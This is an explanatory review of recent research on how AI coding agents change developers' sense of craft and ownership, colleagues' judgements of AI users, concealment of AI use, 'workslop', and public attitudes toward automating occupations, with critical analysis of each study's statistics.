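Some developers say that directing and checking AI has replaced the part of the job that made them feel like developers. Others say AI has made programming fun again, and many report both a gain and a loss. Their reactions seem to depend more on which part of the work they valued than on how long they have done it, though the evidence for this comes from small studies.

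### Why writing code can be part of who someone is

Professional identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from their occupation and its skills. The theory of psychological ownership helps explain why making things matters to professional identity. People come to feel that a thing is theirs by controlling it, getting to know it well, and putting their effort and ideas into it. A programmer who spends three days building a booking system does all of these. If an AI agent builds it in 20 minutes, the programmer still decides what it should do, but knows it less well and has put much less into it. The same is true of a novelist who edits a chapter that a chatbot drafted.

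Programming can also be absorbing. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, cite a survey in which about 73% of 684 open-source developers always or frequently lost track of time while programming. They also cite a survey of 481 programmers, who most enjoyed building new features and were least willing to hand that work to AI. The programmers were happiest to delegate tests and documentation.

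In one survey, 48 programmers rated 26 statements about their work from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. Agreement that they entered deep focus averaged 4.25 without AI and 3.02 with it. Agreement that they had control over the design of the code fell from 4.54 to 3.38, and agreement that they lost track of what code was supposed to do rose from 2.85 to 3.73. All three measures are relevant to the theory of ownership or the experience of absorption. The respondents were volunteers from one university and from online programming communities, and they were comparing AI with their memory of working without it.

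### Five costs at a Danish software company

Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, studied a Danish company with 1,200 employees that makes software for health, tax and other regulated services. The study took place about a year after the company began to promote AI. It did not require anyone to use AI, but it gave staff Anthropic's Claude Code and a five-level "maturity model" for rating their own use, with agents at the top. The researchers interviewed 21 people for about 50 minutes each. Twelve of them later commented on the findings and generally recognised their own experience in them.

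Alami and colleagues identified five psychological costs and counted how many people in each role described each one at least once:

| Cost | What people described | Engineers (10) | Architects (3) | Testers (3) | Managers (5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty distress | Being unable to plan or build stable habits while the tools keep changing | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Accountability anxiety | Answering for work they can't fully vouch for | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
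| Cognitive load intensification | Extra mental effort to check AI's output | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Craft identity disruption | No longer doing the work that defined them | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Meaning and satisfaction erosion | Less pride, enjoyment and sense of ownership | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the account of disrupted craft identity, engineers had shown their skill by writing code, which Claude Code could now do. Their contribution moved from making a solution to judging one, so they found it harder to regard the result as their own. One engineer could say only that he had asked AI for a solution, analysed it and found it good. As this became normal, the job stopped matching how they thought of themselves. Another engineer said that being someone "who writes code is sort of who I was", whereas now he prompted an AI and read what it produced. On this account, the psychological burden is the continuing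 effort to build a new professional identity on a different basis.

Engineers dealt with this in several ways. One began each day by coding by hand to keep the skill. Some came to see their job as delivering software or protecting its overall design, with the code as a means to that end. Others put up with the loss. When the researchers asked one engineer how he coped with the mental burden, he said, "I don't. I just keep going."

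The gap between roles is very unlikely to be chance. If craft disruption were unrelated to role, the chance that all ten engineers would be among the eleven people who described it would be about 1 in 32,000. But how the researchers gathered and coded the interviews could have widened the gap. The interview guide included a question about being responsible for code "you did not write yourself", which gives an engineer more to talk about than a manager. Coding the interviews also depends on judgement, and the paper's text describes testers who felt that their role's standing was in question, while its table shows no craft disruption among them. A nearly identical remark about the final product no longer feeling like one's own work appears under two different participants, which is a reason for some caution about who said what.

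The counts also show only that people mentioned a downside, not how badly it affected them. Interviewers asked about concerns and coping, and the analysis had no matching list of benefits. One architect complained that AI was taking away "all the fun parts" and called himself a "prompt monkey", but he was also delighted that it could build prototypes for him as a developer would.

### Supervisory engineering work

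Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, give the new part of the job a name. "Supervisory engineering work" has three components:

- directing AI, by specifying what is wanted, supplying context and trying again when the output misses the mark
- evaluating its output, by reading it and deciding what to accept, change or reject
- correcting it, by fixing errors and fitting the result into the existing code

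Supervising AI is broader than code review because it includes directing the AI before there is anything to review. The idea comes from "supervisory control", a term researchers on undersea robots used for a person overseeing a machine that acts on its own between interventions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described jobs that automation had reduced to monitoring as "very boring but very responsible". Vella and Blincoe think engineers' supervision is more active than that, because engineers decide prompt by prompt what to hand over. That was probably truer of the tools in their study than of an agent that works alone for an hour.

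Researchers surveyed 158 professional engineers who used AI assistants in October 2024, and 101 in April 2025. The 95 who answered both surveys form a matched cohort. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code than they would without AI. Reviewing code was the only one of six tasks on which respondents, on average, reported spending more time.

In the matched cohort, none of the six tasks changed significantly between the surveys, but the balance between them did. On a five-point scale where 3 means "about the same time as before", the average for designing, writing and refactoring code fell from 2.51 to 2.40, while the average for reviewing, testing and debugging rose from 2.77 to 2.92. The second average was still below 3, so engineers felt they spent slightly less time on checking tasks than they had without AI. Vella and Blincoe suggest that people don't count reading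 an AI's suggestion as "code review", and that supervision doesn't fit the usual categories. This is plausible, but they inferred it from written comments and didn't ask how many hours people spent supervising.

Their figure of 82% also seems to conflict with Mali and colleagues' survey, in which people agreed about equally that they wrote large blocks of original code with AI and without it. But the 82% figure is about time, while Mali and colleagues asked whether people did the activity at all. Some respondents may also count code they got from AI as code they wrote.

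### Productivity and experience

In both of Vella and Blincoe's surveys, 84% of engineers said AI had improved their productivity. Over the same six months, the share of the matched cohort who said AI had worsened at least one aspect of their experience rose from 14% to 27%. The three aspects were mental effort, the speed of feedback and "flow", meaning uninterrupted concentration. Vella and Blincoe call this combination a productivity-experience paradox, because earlier research had found that developers with a better experience are also more productive.

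"Paradox" is a strong word for these results. Average ratings for feedback, mental effort and flow all stayed above the neutral point, so the typical engineer still thought AI improved their experience. Over the six months, the feedback rating improved significantly, while the ratings for mental effort and flow got slightly worse, by amounts that could be chance. Changes in experience did not predict changes in productivity, but 77% of the cohort gave the same productivity rating both times, which left little change to predict.

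The cohort is big enough to show large shifts. The rise from 14% to 27% is a rise from about 13 people to 25. Even in the least favourable case, where all 13 had stopped reporting a problem and 25 others had started, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 7% of the time. If some of the 13 still reported a problem, chance is a less likely explanation. The rise is probably real, although the researchers chose the threshold that defines it.

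The cohort is too small to settle the question about flow. With 94 people answering, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of

2.8 / √94 ≈ 0.29 standard deviations

The flow rating fell by 0.18 points. If individual changes varied by about one point, the study could easily have missed a real fall of that size. It also had no comparison group, and 82% of the cohort changed their combination of tools between surveys, so the change could be due to new tools or to longer use. The sample did not include engineers who had given up on AI.

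### Which parts of supervision are hard?

A more recent survey covers agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, questioned 203 developers in August and September 2026 and asked how mentally demanding they found ten supervision activities. Three stood out, with these shares calling them very or extremely demanding:

- understanding and reviewing code they had not written (59%)
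- keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%)
- dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%)

All three involve getting to know something that someone else made, which is the part of ownership that agents weaken most. Half of the respondents admitted that they sometimes accepted code without a full grasp of it, since starting again would have cost too much time. And 46% were afraid of having to answer for work that they only partly understood or no longer saw as their own. The Danish engineers described the same anxiety, but this sample is larger and more international.

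The same developers were mostly positive about agents, which had reduced the workload of 83% of them and made coding more enjoyable for 72%. But about a quarter of all respondents, or roughly a third of those who enjoyed coding more, agreed both that agents made coding more enjoyable and that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work. Developers can enjoy building a feature with agents and still feel that they didn't achieve much.

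People who found supervision more demanding also tended to report less satisfaction and more self-doubt, but hardly any less enjoyment. The survey was done only once, so it can't show what caused what, and unhappy developers may simply find everything more tiring. The sample was also opt-in, with a small payment offered, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing rushed, duplicated and suspicious ones.

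### Does AI make work more intense?

Work becomes more intense when people have to do more, or do harder things, in the same time. AI could cause this by taking over the easy parts of a job, as with the support agent left with only the long complaints, or by leading employers to expect more.

*Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a preliminary study of software professionals, reports mixed experiences. One participant spent longer reviewing plausible but faulty AI code than it would have taken to write the feature. Another said that managers now assigned more work in less time because they thought AI made everything faster. Others had no difficulty or found their work easier. Workers can also put pressure on themselves. A Danish engineer said he felt he needed to do more because AI let him do more.

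Larger surveys suggest that AI has raised employers' expectations for a sizable minority of workers. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of government workers in several countries, around 80% of users said AI had improved their productivity and around 30% said it had increased how much their employers expected of them.

The average user seems to be working slightly less. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that working time fell by 3.8% among people who had used generative AI in the previous week, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half saw almost no change, a small group saved more than 20%, and a smaller group worked longer. These are workers' own estimates of their hours, and they don't show whether each hour got harder.

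Rising expectations could quickly use up a saving of that size. If AI lets someone do the same work in 3.8% less time, a rise of about 4% in expected output would cancel the saving. If their manager asks for 10% more, they need 5.8% more time than before AI (1.10 × 0.962 = 1.058). Some developers face far larger demands, such as those at the firm that ordered its staff to double their output. Among the IT workers whom Ghosh and colleagues interviewed, one expected shorter hours only if the amount of work stayed the same, and another expected new tasks to fill the time.

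Outside software, the evidence that jobs are turning into supervision is mixed. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites several studies in which knowledge workers' effort moved from producing work to supervising AI. But *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which AI saved knowledge workers time without detectably changing their mix of tasks. Both could be right, because a consultant may write as many reports as before but spend the time on each one differently.

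### Anthropic's 1,250 interviews

In the largest set of interviews on this subject, Anthropic (2025) used its own AI model, Claude, to interview 1,000 workers from a range of occupations, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists for 10 to 15 minutes each. Claude also helped analyse the transcripts.

In the general group, 55% expressed anxiety about AI's effect on their future, while 41% felt secure and believed human skills were irreplaceable. Forty-eight percent had considered moving towards a job that involves managing AI systems. One communications professional expected their role to become one of prompting, overseeing and quality control.

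Anthropic concludes that people want to keep the tasks that define their professional identity and delegate routine ones, but doesn't report what percentage of the general group wants this. The closest figure is the quarter of anxious workers, or about 14% of the whole group, who set limits on their AI use, such as an educator who always wrote their own lesson plans.

All 125 creatives, nearly half of them writers, wanted to stay in control of their work, but many described cases in which they had not. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". A web content writer had gone from 2,000 polished words a day to more than 5,000, which leaves much less time for each sentence. Keeping the central task seems harder in practice than in principle. In the general group, 65% said AI mainly helped them with tasks and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them, but in Anthropic's records of how people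 use Claude, the two kinds of use were about equally common. The records cover different people, so this is only weak evidence that workers delegate more than they realise.

Anthropic, the AI developer that ran this study, has a commercial interest in the answers. It recruited participants through crowdwork platforms, where people do small paid tasks online, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most workers. They knew they were talking to an AI about AI, and the interviewer's instructions included Anthropic's own hypotheses about each group. These features would mostly make the answers more favourable to AI, which makes the 55% more striking. But that figure counts people who voiced some anxiety in a conversation about AI, so it is not comparable with the much smaller share of American employees who think their job is likely to disappear.

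### Developers who enjoy the work more

Many developers see the change as an improvement. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed another 99. The 99 rated how much they enjoyed developing software with agents, compared with working without them, at an average of 5.1 out of 6.

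Their reasons go beyond speed. Agents took over the tedious parts and made unfamiliar areas less daunting to work in. One developer said it was like discovering computers again for the first time. Another, who was on disability, could code again. A third, a developer and data analyst for 20 years, would never return to coding by hand. Developers like these seem to see their job as making software, and typing code as the slow part of it.

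They also kept control of the work. On average they changed the agent's code about half the time, and half of them mentioned setting the design or architecture themselves. None said agents could replace human decisions. Huang and colleagues conclude that experienced developers enjoy agents as long as they remain in control, which fits the theory of ownership. A developer who plans the system, rejects bad changes and understands the result still has two of the three routes to feeling that the system is theirs.

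The survey sample leaned heavily towards enthusiasts. The researchers invited 4,141 people who had been active in AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and about 6% responded. The 13 developers they observed are a useful check, because that part of the study focused on people who had taken up AI because of work requirements, and they were positive too. But the researchers found nearly all of them through personal contacts, and someone who hated the tools would be unlikely to volunteer for a demonstration.

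Some developers see both gains and losses in working with AI. *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) draws on interviews that asked about moments of joy in programming. One developer grieved for the deep immersion he used to feel and compared working with agents to air-traffic control. Another accepted that he got more done with AI but felt that something real had gone. The paper concludes that the craft has changed but still exists.

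### Is it experience or role?

Experience may explain the split, since people who spent decades mastering a skill have more to lose. Mali and colleagues found some support for this. Averaged across all 26 statements, programmers with at least five years' experience rated work with AI 0.64 points lower than work without it. For those with less experience, the gap was 0.10 points, which could be chance.

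The lower average shows that experienced programmers noticed a bigger change, partly because they had more experience of programming without AI to compare it with. Of the 14 less experienced people, 12 had programmed without AI for two years or less. This does not mean that experienced programmers enjoyed AI less, because many of the statements describe activities, such as searching documentation, that few people would mind doing less often. For single statements, such as the one on deep focus, the difference between the groups was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

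Experience doesn't explain the results of the other studies either. Huang and colleagues' enthusiastic respondents had worked as developers for almost 13 years on average. At the Danish company, nearly everyone had at least ten years in the industry, but the engineers described a loss of craft and most of the architects, testers and managers did not. The one junior engineer, who had two years' experience, also described it.

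Role fits better, and Alami and colleagues propose a possible reason: the harms rise with "agency displacement", the extent to which AI takes over the activities through which people use their judgement and skill. AI takes over an engineer's central activity, writing code, but gives an architect a quick way to try out designs. Job titles are only a rough guide, though, because two engineers on the same team could react in opposite ways if one loved solving puzzles in code and the other loved seeing customers use the product.

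Personality may also matter. *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization* (Valovy, 2025) reports that matching roles to personality raised professional programmers' motivation by an average of 23%. The dissertation sorts people into types such as the "Explorer", who is open to new things, and the "Craftsperson", who is more anxious and solitary. It suggests that these types prefer different ways of working with AI, which is a reason to let developers choose how they use it.

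To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask developers, before they start using agents, which parts of the job they value, and then follow them for a year or two. They would also need to record how much control each developer keeps, because one who chooses to use agents and one whose manager scores their "AI maturity" may feel very differently about the same tasks.

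## How do colleagues treat people who use AI?

In most experiments, people think less of a colleague who used AI, even when the work is identical. The penalty is largest among people who don't use AI themselves, and it did not appear in a large study of engineers at one company, nearly all of whom used AI. But workers there objected strongly to colleagues who pass on AI output without checking it.

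### Measuring the penalty

Experimenters show raters the same work or the same worker, and tell a randomly chosen group of them that the person used AI. The difference between that group's ratings and the other raters' is the social evaluation penalty.

Studies use different rating scales, so researchers often divide the gap by the standard deviation, which measures how much ratings vary:

d = (average rating with AI − average rating without AI) / standard deviation of ratings

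If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of −0.31 means the average AI user would be rated at about the 38th percentile of people who didn't use AI.

### Lazier, less competent and less trusted

In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) report four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to judge them badly for using AI at work, and others did.

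In Reif and colleagues' *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), raters thought employees who got help from AI were lazier, less diligent and less competent than employees who got help from another source or no help at all. The other sources included colleagues and ordinary software, according to *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, a Fuqua School of Business podcast with the three researchers. So the lower ratings seem to be specific to AI, rather than a response to getting help. In a hiring task that gave participants a financial reason to choose well, those who didn't use AI themselves were also less likely to hire people who did.

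Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in 13 experiments, on tasks from analytics to creative writing, that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI, even if only for proofreading. They also argue that people trust a human who discloses AI use less than an AI agent doing the same task alone, because it is unclear who is responsible for shared work. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiments.

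This creates a problem for employers who require disclosure. If two accountants have AI proofread a report and only one admits it, that accountant loses trust and the other doesn't.

### Engineers judging the same code

*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of programmers. In it, 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company rated a short piece of code that another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. They rated the writer's competence 9% lower when they thought the writer had used AI (d = −0.31).

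The penalty was larger for women and older workers. Tech Monitor reports that male engineers who had not adopted AI judged women who used it 26% more harshly than men who used it. That figure must come from a small part of the sample. If the researchers split the raters evenly by AI use and by the author's gender, about 256 people rated a woman who had used AI, and at most about 150 of them would have been non-adopters.

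The company installed a coding assistant on every work device and promoted it to all staff (Çıtak 2025, *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*). Yet records from 28,698 engineers in 2024 showed low and unequal use, and only about 41% adopted it. The researchers believe the penalty discouraged people from using it. Their experiment shows that the penalty exists, but not how much of the low uptake it caused. The 2024 tool mostly completed code as engineers typed, and some may not have found it worth the trouble.

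### Paying to punish AI users

Giving someone a low rating is free, but Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would give up money to punish someone for using AI. In the first stage, participants counted emojis in five picture grids and earned 20 pence for each correct count. Some could press a button to see an AI model's answer, which was always right.

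In the second stage, 491 people, chosen to resemble the British population, each received 40 pence, which they could spend to reduce the earnings of people who had earned the full £1 bonus in the first stage. Each penny spent took 5 pence from the other person, and nobody received that money. Participants made this choice for people who had used AI on anywhere from none to all five of the tasks, sometimes knowing the real number and sometimes only the number the person had reported.

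| Tasks done with AI | Share of bonus destroyed, real use known | Share of bonus destroyed, use self-reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants also destroyed about 10% of the bonus of people who had no access to AI, so AI use accounts for about 26 of the 36 percentage points at the highest level. Destroying 36% of the bonus cost a participant about 7 pence, and half of the participants spent 4 pence or less.

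People who said they had not used AI lost slightly more than people known not to have used it, perhaps because some participants didn't believe them. Niszczota and Grützner conclude that honest workers can't escape suspicion once AI is available. A gap of less than 2 points is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially as people who reported no use did not lose significantly more than people who never had access to AI.

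Counting emojis also has little purpose except to earn money for effort, so using AI for it looks like cheating. A manager who needs a budget by Friday has more reason to care whether it is correct than how long it took.

### A workplace where nearly everyone uses AI

Butler and colleagues ran their experiment with 447 software engineers at Microsoft in October and November 2025. About 98% of them used AI to write code at least occasionally. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the accompanying message said that AI had helped and whether the author was a Level 1 engineer or a much more senior principal engineer.

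Disclosing AI use did not detectably change ratings of the author's competence (d = −0.07), the author's laziness or the code itself. On the study's own competence scale, the 95% range for the effect ran from a penalty of 0.13 to a bonus of 0.06. The penalty at the Chinese company would be about 0.28 on that scale, which is outside that range.

The study's main weakness is that some engineers may not have noticed the disclosure, which was one sentence in a short message. Among reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the author had disclosed using it, compared with 7 of 236 when the author had not, so at least some engineers noticed. If only half did, the penalty among those who noticed could be as large as 0.26, nearly the same as at the Chinese company. Participants may also have been reluctant to seem hostile to AI, because they worked for a company that sells AI coding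 tools and had to email their results to the study's coordinator.

The same engineers did judge authors by their seniority. For the same code, they rated a junior author's competence 0.18 standard deviations lower than a senior author's, and the code itself 0.15 standard deviations lower. Senior and junior reviewers did this to a similar degree. The author's seniority didn't affect whether reviewers would recommend them for a job. Seniority was easier to notice than the AI disclosure, because the author's rank appeared beside their name and photo at the top of the page.

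### Does the penalty fade as more people use AI?

Several results suggest that people who use AI themselves penalize other users less. At the Chinese company, the penalty was −0.46 among engineers who had not adopted AI and −0.02 among those who had. In Reif and colleagues' hiring task, the people who turned away AI users were those who didn't use AI themselves. In the emoji experiment, regular AI users also increased their punishment less steeply as the other person's AI use rose.

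The figures from the two companies also fit together. With 41% of engineers using AI, the average penalty at the Chinese company should be about

0.59 × (−0.46) + 0.41 × (−0.02) ≈ −0.28

which is close to the −0.31 the researchers found. If 98% of engineers used AI, as at Microsoft, the same calculation gives

0.02 × (−0.46) + 0.98 × (−0.02) ≈ −0.03

which is well within the range that Butler and colleagues found.

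This assumes that people who start using AI come to think like those who already use it. Early adopters may never have looked down on AI users, in which case persuading their colleagues to adopt AI would not change those colleagues' opinions. The Microsoft result is some evidence against that possibility, since a workforce where nearly everyone uses AI must include some reluctant users. But people who choose to work at Microsoft may be unusually comfortable with AI.

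Schilke and Reimann expect the penalty to last. In their experiments it was smaller among people who were favourable to technology, but it did not disappear. In the emoji experiment, however, punishment rose less steeply with AI use among people who regularly used AI themselves, while liking technology or knowing about AI made no such difference. Schilke and Reimann's result on attitudes to technology is therefore a weaker guide to what will happen as AI use spreads. A direct test would give AI tools to randomly chosen workers and compare how they rate colleagues who use AI before and after getting the tools.

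The penalty will probably shrink as more workers use AI, but AI is not yet as common in most workplaces as it is at Microsoft. Early in 2026, only about 41% of American employees worked for an employer that had adopted it. The Microsoft engineers also judged authors who had used AI as an assistant, and they might be less generous to a colleague who let an agent write everything. In a 2020 study, which predates modern chatbots, software engineers rejected code changes more often when they thought a machine had produced them.

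Colleagues may also come to resent what others achieve with AI. *Inspired or entitled?*, a 2026 paper, argues that as AI becomes standard, knowing who uses it will tell people less, and they will respond more to what colleagues achieve with it. Their response depends partly on how closely their tasks are connected to that colleague's.

### Hiding AI use

Workers who expect a penalty for using AI have a reason to hide it. In Anthropic's interviews, 69% of the general group mentioned stigma. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* describes how workers conceal their use, based on interviews with 19 knowledge workers in the winter of 2024–25. One, who worked in law, avoided mentioning AI to older colleagues because they looked down on it. Another used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and didn't tell her. She "thought I was a genius", he said, and he liked the idea that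 she would come to him again.

Some people hid their AI use for reasons other than shame. Several took pride in correcting AI output so well that nobody could tell where it came from. A lecturer checked his own writing for words that suggested AI use, such as "delves", because he looked for the same words to catch students. Others thought colleagues wanted an answer and didn't care how it was found.

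Whatever the motive, hiding AI use makes it harder for colleagues to learn from one another. For example, a software engineer in the study found out in a team meeting that others were using Copilot to write tests, which he had not thought of doing.

Freelancers often have a different reason for not mentioning AI. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers and found that 39% told clients about AI use only if asked, while 12% told them from the start. Most thought AI was too ordinary to mention and were not afraid of the client's reaction. One compared it to discussing which software you use to send emails.

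In surveys of 100 freelancers and 145 clients, 26% of clients expected freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 9% of freelancers said they would. About 64% of freelancers thought clients could detect AI use most of the time, while clients rated their own ability to do so only slightly above the middle of the scale. A freelancer may therefore think a client knows about the AI use and accepts it, while the client feels deceived on finding out.

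Written policies help only if both sides read them the same way. Freelancers were more willing to disclose AI use when a client's policy encouraged it. When a policy banned AI, clients still expected freelancers to admit using it, but freelancers often reasoned that an admission would only prove their misconduct.

The form of disclosure may matter too. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026), a survey of heavy AI users with 52 complete responses, found that willingness to disclose depended more on community norms and the fear of losing credit than on pride in the work. Some respondents were happy to explain how they had used AI but disliked a simple label, which might suggest that they had done nothing themselves. The Microsoft experiment used a label of that kind.

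### Unchecked work and "workslop"

Many workers care more about whether a colleague checked the work than whether the colleague disclosed using AI. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees. One question asked what they considered good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches them. About 990 people answered in their own words, and these were the most common themes along with two less common ones:

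| What people expected of the sender | Share who raised it |
| --- | --- |
| Read and verify the work before sending it | 64% |
| Understand it well enough to explain and answer for it | 22% |
| Avoid leaving the checking and editing to the recipient | 19% |
| Question the AI's answer instead of simply accepting it | 17% |
| Say that AI was involved, and how much | 12% |
| Avoid using AI for personal messages or to assess co-workers | 6% |

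The 12% counts only people who thought to mention disclosure, so it doesn't measure total support for it. Still, five times as many mentioned checking. Another 5% saw no need for special disclosure, or thought the real lapse was failing to use AI.

"Workslop" is AI output that looks finished but that the recipient has to correct or work out the meaning of. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey of American desk workers in which 38% had received workslop and estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. Earlier estimates suggest that the average user of generative AI works 3.8% less, or about 6.6 hours a month in a full-time job. The two figures describe different people, but they suggest that someone who both used AI and received workslop could lose about half the time they had saved.

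A warning label doesn't solve this. Some Microsoft employees particularly disliked a note asking them to verify AI-generated content, because they thought the sender should have done the checking. Others looked for stock phrases and long dashes as signs that nobody had read a document. That encourages senders to remove the signs, as the office workers who hid their AI use did. The reader benefits if the sender also corrects the content, but if the sender only changes the wording, the errors remain and the reader is less likely to suspect them.

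Annoyance at workslop differs from the social evaluation penalty, which experiments measure while holding the quality of the work constant. This difference helps explain how Microsoft engineers could show no detectable bias against AI users while many of the company's employees complained about them. The sender isn't always the only one at fault. One employee admitted dumping work into AI "because they tell me to".

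### Asking AI instead of a colleague

AI may also change how often colleagues talk to each other. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, asked 248 American knowledge workers to imagine preparing a presentation due that day. In some scenarios they had already worked on a task with AI, and in others without it. They then rated on a five-point scale how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback.

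Participants' intention to seek help was 0.24 points lower on average when they had used AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points), then for getting feedback on a draft (0.26). The drops for finding information and for seeking reassurance were small enough that they could be due to chance. One participant said AI would give better ideas than co-workers. Whether AI assisted with the task or did it for them made no significant difference.

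Whether colleagues could see the conversation with AI mattered much more. Intention to seek help was 0.31 points lower when people used AI privately than when they used it in a shared workspace. Half of the AI scenarios were private, so compared with working without AI, the drop was about 0.39 points for private use and about 0.09 for shared use. Participants said that colleagues who could see the conversation would already know the background and see that the person asking had tried to solve the problem first.

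Participants said what they would do in imagined situations, and in a real one they might still ask a colleague for help. The researchers also recruited only people who used AI at least a few times a week and did not distrust it. Other evidence is mixed. Chow and colleagues cite a survey of service employees in China in which those who worked more with AI asked for less help, but also research in which frequent AI users were lonelier and helped their colleagues more.

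Chow and colleagues suggest that non-managers' relationships with colleagues are more vulnerable. In the AI scenarios, junior staff scored 0.50 points lower than managers on intention to seek help, and senior staff who weren't managers scored 0.41 points lower. But the comparison included only 21 managers. It also left out the scenarios without AI, so managers may be more willing to ask for help in general.

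Junior staff are still a particular concern because they have the most to learn from colleagues, and the Microsoft experiment suggests that reviewers already rate their work lower because of their rank. Asking a chatbot lets them avoid looking incompetent and spares busy colleagues some routine questions. But if a new analyst asks AI why a client's figures don't add up, their manager may never discover that the analyst has misunderstood how the client reports revenue. The analyst may also miss the chance to get to know the person who would have explained it.

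Shared AI workspaces would let the manager see the question, but a junior employee who asks AI in private to avoid embarrassment might not ask at all if the whole team could read the conversation.

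## Which work do people want to keep for humans?

Americans most want to keep humans in jobs built on care, counselling and spiritual guidance. In many other jobs, they say they would accept AI if it did the work better and more cheaply. When asked about their own tasks, most workers want to hand over the repetitive ones and stay involved in much of the rest.

### Objections to performance and objections of principle

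Some people object to AI doing a job because they think it is bad at it, too slow or too expensive. This objection should fade as AI improves. For example, a patient who refuses an AI diagnosis because AI misses tumours might accept one from a more accurate system. Others object on principle, however well AI performs. A widow who doesn't want a machine to conduct her husband's funeral probably wouldn't change her mind if it could give a better sermon.

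Some people would still object to AI doing certain work if it performed better, and their reasons aren't always moral. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *what will remain for people to do* separates "preference limits", where people prefer that a human provide something, from "moral limits", where a task may need a human's moral judgment. Someone can prefer to watch human runners without thinking it wrong for robots to race. A person with a preference can pay for the human version, while a person with a moral objection may want nobody to use the machine.

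### Friis and Riley's 940 occupations

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate the two kinds of objection in a 2025 survey of 2,357 American adults, with quotas to match the census. Participants rated a sample of occupations from a list of 940. They rated each occupation twice, first for AI as it is now and then for an AI that could do the job better than a person at lower cost, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

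The public supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and 58% with the better, cheaper AI. These are shares of occupations, not of people or jobs, so file clerks count as much as cashiers, who are far more numerous. Another 12% of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, stayed off limits because people found automating them morally repugnant. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post that reprints the paper's abstract, lists five of the highest and five of the lowest scores on the researchers' repugnance scale, which runs from 1 to 7:

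| High repugnance | Score | Low repugnance | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clergy | 5.91 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | File clerks | 2.17 |

Three of the low-scoring occupations are skilled knowledge work. Biostatisticians, for example, can expect little public sympathy on moral grounds, despite their training.

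Friis and Riley conclude that resistance in most occupations comes from concerns about performance, but their figures support a weaker claim. The public didn't support automating 70% of occupations today. Better AI changed that for 28% of all occupations, which is 40% of those the public didn't support automating. If the off-limits occupations are all among those that never gained support, they make up another 12% of all occupations. In the remaining 30%, the largest group, people still wouldn't support automation by a superior AI but didn't find it repugnant enough to rule out. They may have been thinking of the people who would lose their jobs, or may have doubted that AI would become superior.

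The result for any single occupation is very uncertain. The survey produced 23,570 ratings, or about 25 for each occupation, and with 25 people and a share of 50% the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 / 25) ≈ 0.196

or about 20 percentage points. If an occupation counts as supported when more than half of its raters agree, one that only 40% of the public would automate has about a 15% chance of passing by luck. The main results avoid much of this problem because they count across all 940 occupations, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The rise from 30% to 58% is sturdier still, since the same people rated both versions. But the ranking of individual occupations deserves little weight. If ratings of an occupation typically vary by about two points, its average score has a margin of about 0.8, which is enough to separate clergy from file clerks but not from athletes.

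Occupations that the public wants to protect tend to pay more and to employ a disproportionate share of White and female workers. Friis and Riley warn that resistance to AI could therefore widen economic and racial inequality while narrowing the gap between men and women. Childcare is a clear exception to the pattern on pay, since the public wants to protect it but it is poorly paid.

People object much less to AI as an assistant. In *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, 94% to 96% of respondents accepted AI as a tool that supports human work. This is easy to agree to because the question doesn't involve anyone losing a job.

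### Would a better AI win people over?

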